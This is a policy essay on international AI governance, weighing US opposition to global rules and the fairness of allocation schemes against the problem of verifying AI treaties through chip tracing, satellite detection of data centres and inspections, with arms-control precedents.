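In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argued that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". He also warned that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back the benefits of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Trump made the case more bluntly to Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

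Parts of this argument are strong. Baerbock's own remark about 193 members supports the claim that global rules would be slow to make, and they could be out of date before they took effect. Countries do differ in what they need from AI. The principle that each government should regulate AI at home also seems to pass the role-reversal test, since the United States would let other governments do the same.

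It fits American practice less well. The November chip rule applies to data centres in countries that had no say in it. The United States may have good security reasons for this, but it is governing AI beyond its borders. Local rules also do little to protect against harm from abroad. For example, no Australian law could have made OpenAI test its agents more carefully in California.

The American government offers technology instead of global rules. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 to promote packages of chips, software and models, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In New Delhi, Kratsios added a version of the Peace Corps for technology and World Bank funding to help countries buy AI systems, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. eeNews Europe describes a plan to include selected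 foreign AI companies in the American packages. Kratsios said buyers could keep sensitive data within their borders, and called this "real AI sovereignty". The American offer meets part of the demand for access, although most of it is an offer to sell.

Closer partners can join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure chip and mineral supplies. India joined during the New Delhi summit, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Ten more partners, including Chile, Panama and the European Union, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The group's declaration is not binding. The State Department has since offered funding for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot that tracks shipments through Panama's ports.

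Tanner and colleagues report that many of the members want reassurance that they will keep their access to the best American models, because the American government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A partner that builds its public services on American models has no vote on such decisions.

### Texts, seats and resources

Fairness arguments have had their clearest success in the allocation of seats. The United States and China can together hold at most a tenth of the places on a panel, a limit one would not expect from the distribution of chips or money. The rule reflects a principle of balanced representation, and the United States could not stop it. But developing countries also have a large majority in the General Assembly, so the result may owe as much to their votes as to their arguments. The panel was also easy for other powerful governments to accept because it cannot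 tell them what to do.

The language of fairness now appears in almost every text, from the UN resolution's goal of closing digital divides to New Delhi's promise of shared benefits. Working out what the arguments changed would require comparing successive drafts to see which demands powerful governments accepted, which they weakened, and what the Group of 77 gave up. As with the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, the final wording has no dates or amounts that would let anyone identify a breach.

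There is least evidence that commitments to fairness have affected the resources these countries receive. In July 2026 Baerbock said that a proposed UN fund for AI would not exist before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The American and Chinese offers may well deliver more, but competition explains them at least as well as fairness does. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. A country that both powers want as a partner can ask each for better terms without appealing to fairness, which is the only argument available to a poorer country that neither is courting. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much computing power each country received, at what price, and whether its supplier could take it away.

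The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The chairs' task is more demanding than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for governing AI. The General Assembly will then review both bodies and decide whether to continue them.

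## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI?

Governments that limited battleships, missiles and tariffs usually had years to notice a breach and respond to it. With advanced AI, governments may have only months, and private companies own most of the equipment.

### How long a lead lasts

A breakthrough in AI could be worth more than a new missile if it speeds up the next breakthrough. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks looking for this effect at Anthropic in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If that feedback strengthens, a developer six months ahead could pull further ahead every month, and its rivals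 might never be able to retaliate in kind.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI could soon alter the balance of power among nations and that the United States has limited time to secure its lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back, but chip forecasts support part of its case. The research group Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over the Chinese chipmaker Huawei in usable high-speed memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these forecasts imply that Huawei will produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

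But models are easier to copy than chip factories. Fudan University reports Anthropic's warning that Chinese laboratories could use foreign data centres and distillation to narrow the gap to a few months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a rival that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Gan chose these figures to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate real countries' abilities. Progress may also be slower than tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in everyday work at OpenAI and Google than the best-known forecasts imply.

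Whether retaliation can hold an AI agreement together depends on whether a lead in AI would last. In the fishing game, retaliation could not deter a cheat who gained a large enough permanent lead, however patient the players were. A cheat whose rival caught up within a year would have much more to lose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) concludes that rivals have most reason to accept monitoring when neither can be sure that a lead will last, because a government that expects its lead to be decisive gains little by warning the other side. The evidence from 2026 leaves open whether a lead would last, so even the leader has some reason to negotiate. The danger of an accident that would harm both countries, whoever was ahead, is another reason.

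### Limits that go out of date

METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026. The first American-Soviet talks on strategic arms took two and a half years. If METR's trend continued for that long, the task length would grow about 300-fold.

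Better training methods would also weaken whatever limit governments agreed on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, in two years it would take about 1,100 at the slower rate and about three at the faster one. A naval treaty could keep the same tonnage limit for a decade, but an AI treaty would have to lower its limit repeatedly, and each revision would reopen the argument about what was fair.

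In Gan's model, both countries stop building stronger AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the agreement lasts, the faster a government that cheated would reach the frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the main example, both countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start.

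### What inspectors could check

Most verification proposals focus on computing power. The UN (2025) called it one of the most promising things to check because advanced models need it. Daley places large data centres between missile silos, which satellites can count, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Thousands of chips in one building need a lot of power and cooling, which makes the building easier to detect, but its purpose is harder to verify because it may serve online shopping, scientific research and espionage.

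*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, because their cooling plants are large. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site with 1,000 H100s uses much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The threshold rests on a single test, which found all the sampled data centres above 10 megawatts and none of the four below. A government that deliberately hid a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

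Ownership records provide a separate check. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require far more precise monitoring. It would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold about one six-hundredth of what satellites can reliably find. The draft therefore relies on governments to declare their chips, gather them in registered centres and accept continuous inspection there.

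Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests comparing a building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. But counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already record chip use, network traffic and power consumption. Power readings alone, however, can't distinguish training a model from simulating the climate.

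To close that gap, a treaty could require governments to declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors would then rerun part of the declared work and check that the results matched. Such checking exists only on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot on a single rack of chips and a test site where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment of another firm, Lucid Computing. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, an institute that favours halting advanced AI development, warns that existing chips may not resist tampering by a well-resourced state.

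| What needs checking | Usable in late 2026 | Still proposed or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images | Finding small or well-hidden sites |
| Number of chips | Ownership records; counts on site, with permission | Tracing the last million or so |
| Location of exported chips | Company records | Remote location checks, perhaps within a year |
| Training runs | Usage data from cloud companies | Proof that a declaration is true, beyond small pilots |
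| A model's abilities | Tests by companies and outsiders | Tests that keep pace with new models |

Avellar and Grunewald estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that checks on a chip's location, user and purpose could be in place in about a year. A bill in the US Congress would require location tracking on exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects governments to be able to verify rules for data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort.

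Much larger plans depend on tools that do not yet exist. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal written as a scenario, the United States and China agree to delay building AI that far exceeds human ability until 2040. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs declarations and new equipment covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. The project concedes in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems have not been built.

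Timing matters more with advanced AI than it did with missiles. The Soviet Union could dismantle its illegal radar years after satellites found it, but a government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a trained model. Barnett notes that the files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running such a model takes only a few chips, even though training it may take tens of thousands.

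### Companies and judges

Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. A government could therefore sign an AI treaty without knowing what its companies' newest models can do, whereas navies ordered their own battleships and knew what they had. Anthropic invited METR in and shared internal data, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, so it would presumably show a Chinese inspector less.

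In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Vice President JD Vance expressed the same worry when asked about a pause, saying that he did not know, because China might not pause too (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

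It is also unclear who would decide whether a country had broken an AI agreement. Trade disputes go to panels of judges, even though the United States has left the appeal body empty. The dispute over the Soviet radar had no judge and lasted six years. A dispute over AI might depend on whether two training runs in different cities, each just under the limit, counted as one. The model could be finished and copied before the governments settled that question.

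### Three ways to divide computing power

Suppose state A has 100 units of computing power and state B has 40, and they agree that there should be a limit.

| Proposal | A keeps | B keeps | A gives up | B gives up | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | None |
| Equal cut of half | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Freeze | 100 | 40 | Future growth | Future growth | 2.5 to 1 |

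The ceiling favours B, which loses nothing and ends up level with A. Halving preserves A's lead, although B could object that, as the poorer country, it is less able to give up half of what it has. Who gains from the freeze depends on what would have happened without it. If A would have grown to 200 units in two years and B to 120, the freeze protects A, because B was catching up. If B would have reached only 60, the freeze keeps B from falling further behind.

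Role reversal rules out some demands. A could not insist that B halve its computing power while A only froze its own. Nor could it inspect B's data centres while refusing inspection of its own, or count the chips B rents abroad while ignoring those its own companies keep there. The test also requires A to ask whether it would accept a freeze if B had the 100 units. A government that says the leading country should never share its advantage would find it hard to answer yes.

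But if both governments answer honestly, all three proposals can survive. A may sincerely believe that nobody should have to scrap what they have built, and B may sincerely believe that countries facing the same danger should have the same means. Bargaining power would then determine which proposal prevails, much as it settled the 5:5:3 ratio for battleships. The two governments would also have to agree on what to count. If they counted chips and A's were three times as fast, an equal ceiling would leave A with three times the computing power.

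A fair division might also fail to make anyone safer. Suppose it takes 30 units to train a dangerous model. The ceiling and the freeze leave both countries able to train one. Halving leaves only A able to, which is the result B fears most. If the requirement falls to 10 units a year later, B can do it too with its remaining 20. A ban on any training run above 5 units would apply equally to both countries, however much computing power they owned, and each could accept it even if it were in the other's position. But the ban would be much harder to check than a limit on total computing power, and A would still have more computing power for everything else.

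Equality also makes cheating harder to deter in Gan's model. A rival with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An equal ceiling may therefore need the most inspectors.

### Agreements that need less goodwill

Rivals can begin with steps so small that neither loses much if the other cheats. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons through parallel announcements. For AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests exchanging selected warnings and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adding subjects in phases, modeled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. The policy group IFP wants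 the existing AI dialogue to prepare verification measures.

The objection to small steps is that they take time. The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, two months after the governments discussed it, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). At that pace, a window like Gan's 18.9 months could end before the governments limited anything important.

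The INF Treaty is a good precedent for equal inspection. Its inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the inspectors could rely on physical measurements that trained experts could confirm independently, but that nothing comparable yet exists for predicting harm from an AI system.

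Equal visits can also expose the two sides unequally. If A's computing power were spread over 20 sites and B's over eight, eight visits a year would cover all of B's sites and 40 percent of A's. Yet A might lose more, because it had more secrets to steal. Daley describes how such fears can create a cycle in which a government worried about spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain of compliance, and the rival then demands more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

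Governments could also publish their reasons for each restriction. For a chip rule, they could state which military use it aims to prevent and how powerful a chip must be to serve that use. A charge that only raised money would then be hard to defend as a security measure. A WTO panel set a precedent when it rejected the poorly explained "public morals" defence of American tariffs on China, although the tariffs stayed in place. Governments will also say, sometimes truthfully, that a full explanation would reveal what their spies know.

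An outside body could make findings that neither government trusts the other to make. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for an AI organisation that would work with companies as the chemical weapons inspectorate does, and collect data through a network like the one that detects nuclear tests. Suspicious data would automatically trigger a special inspection, because governments seldom demand one when the country has a powerful protector. Friedman replies that the parties would still have to trust the equipment, the inspectors and whoever resolved disputes. The United States and China are also powerful enough to ignore a finding.

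Shared technical work could make such a body easier to trust. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues from the United States, China and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on checking AI commitments. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend starting with direct oversight of laboratories under two-country agreements while governments build an international institution. That would be quicker, but it would leave the two rivals to judge each other.

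### Respect and delay

Better monitoring does not give a government a reason to sign an agreement or stay in it. Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but cannot make either country keep accepting the terms as their relative power changes. People who think fairness still matters can point to Japan, where resentment of the battleship ratio helped opponents of the naval treaties. China's foreign ministry has already objected to what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. A treaty that permanently limited China to 40 percent of American computing power would probably cause similar resentment. A country that abandoned an AI agreement might catch up in months, whereas Japan needed years to build a larger fleet after leaving the naval treaties.

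Holding out for fair terms can leave everyone with no limits at all, as happened in the 1946 dispute over who should disarm first. The Center for American Progress calls time the scarcest thing in managing AI. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. If that is right, an unequal limit next year could protect both countries better than an equal one in 2032.

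The country that is ahead has an interest in arguing that an agreement is urgent, because a quick freeze preserves its lead. Giving the agreement an end date would make this argument more credible, since the country behind would accept a lower limit only temporarily. It would also give that country some leverage, as the NPT's original end date did for states without nuclear weapons. But an AI agreement might expire just when the models had become most dangerous.
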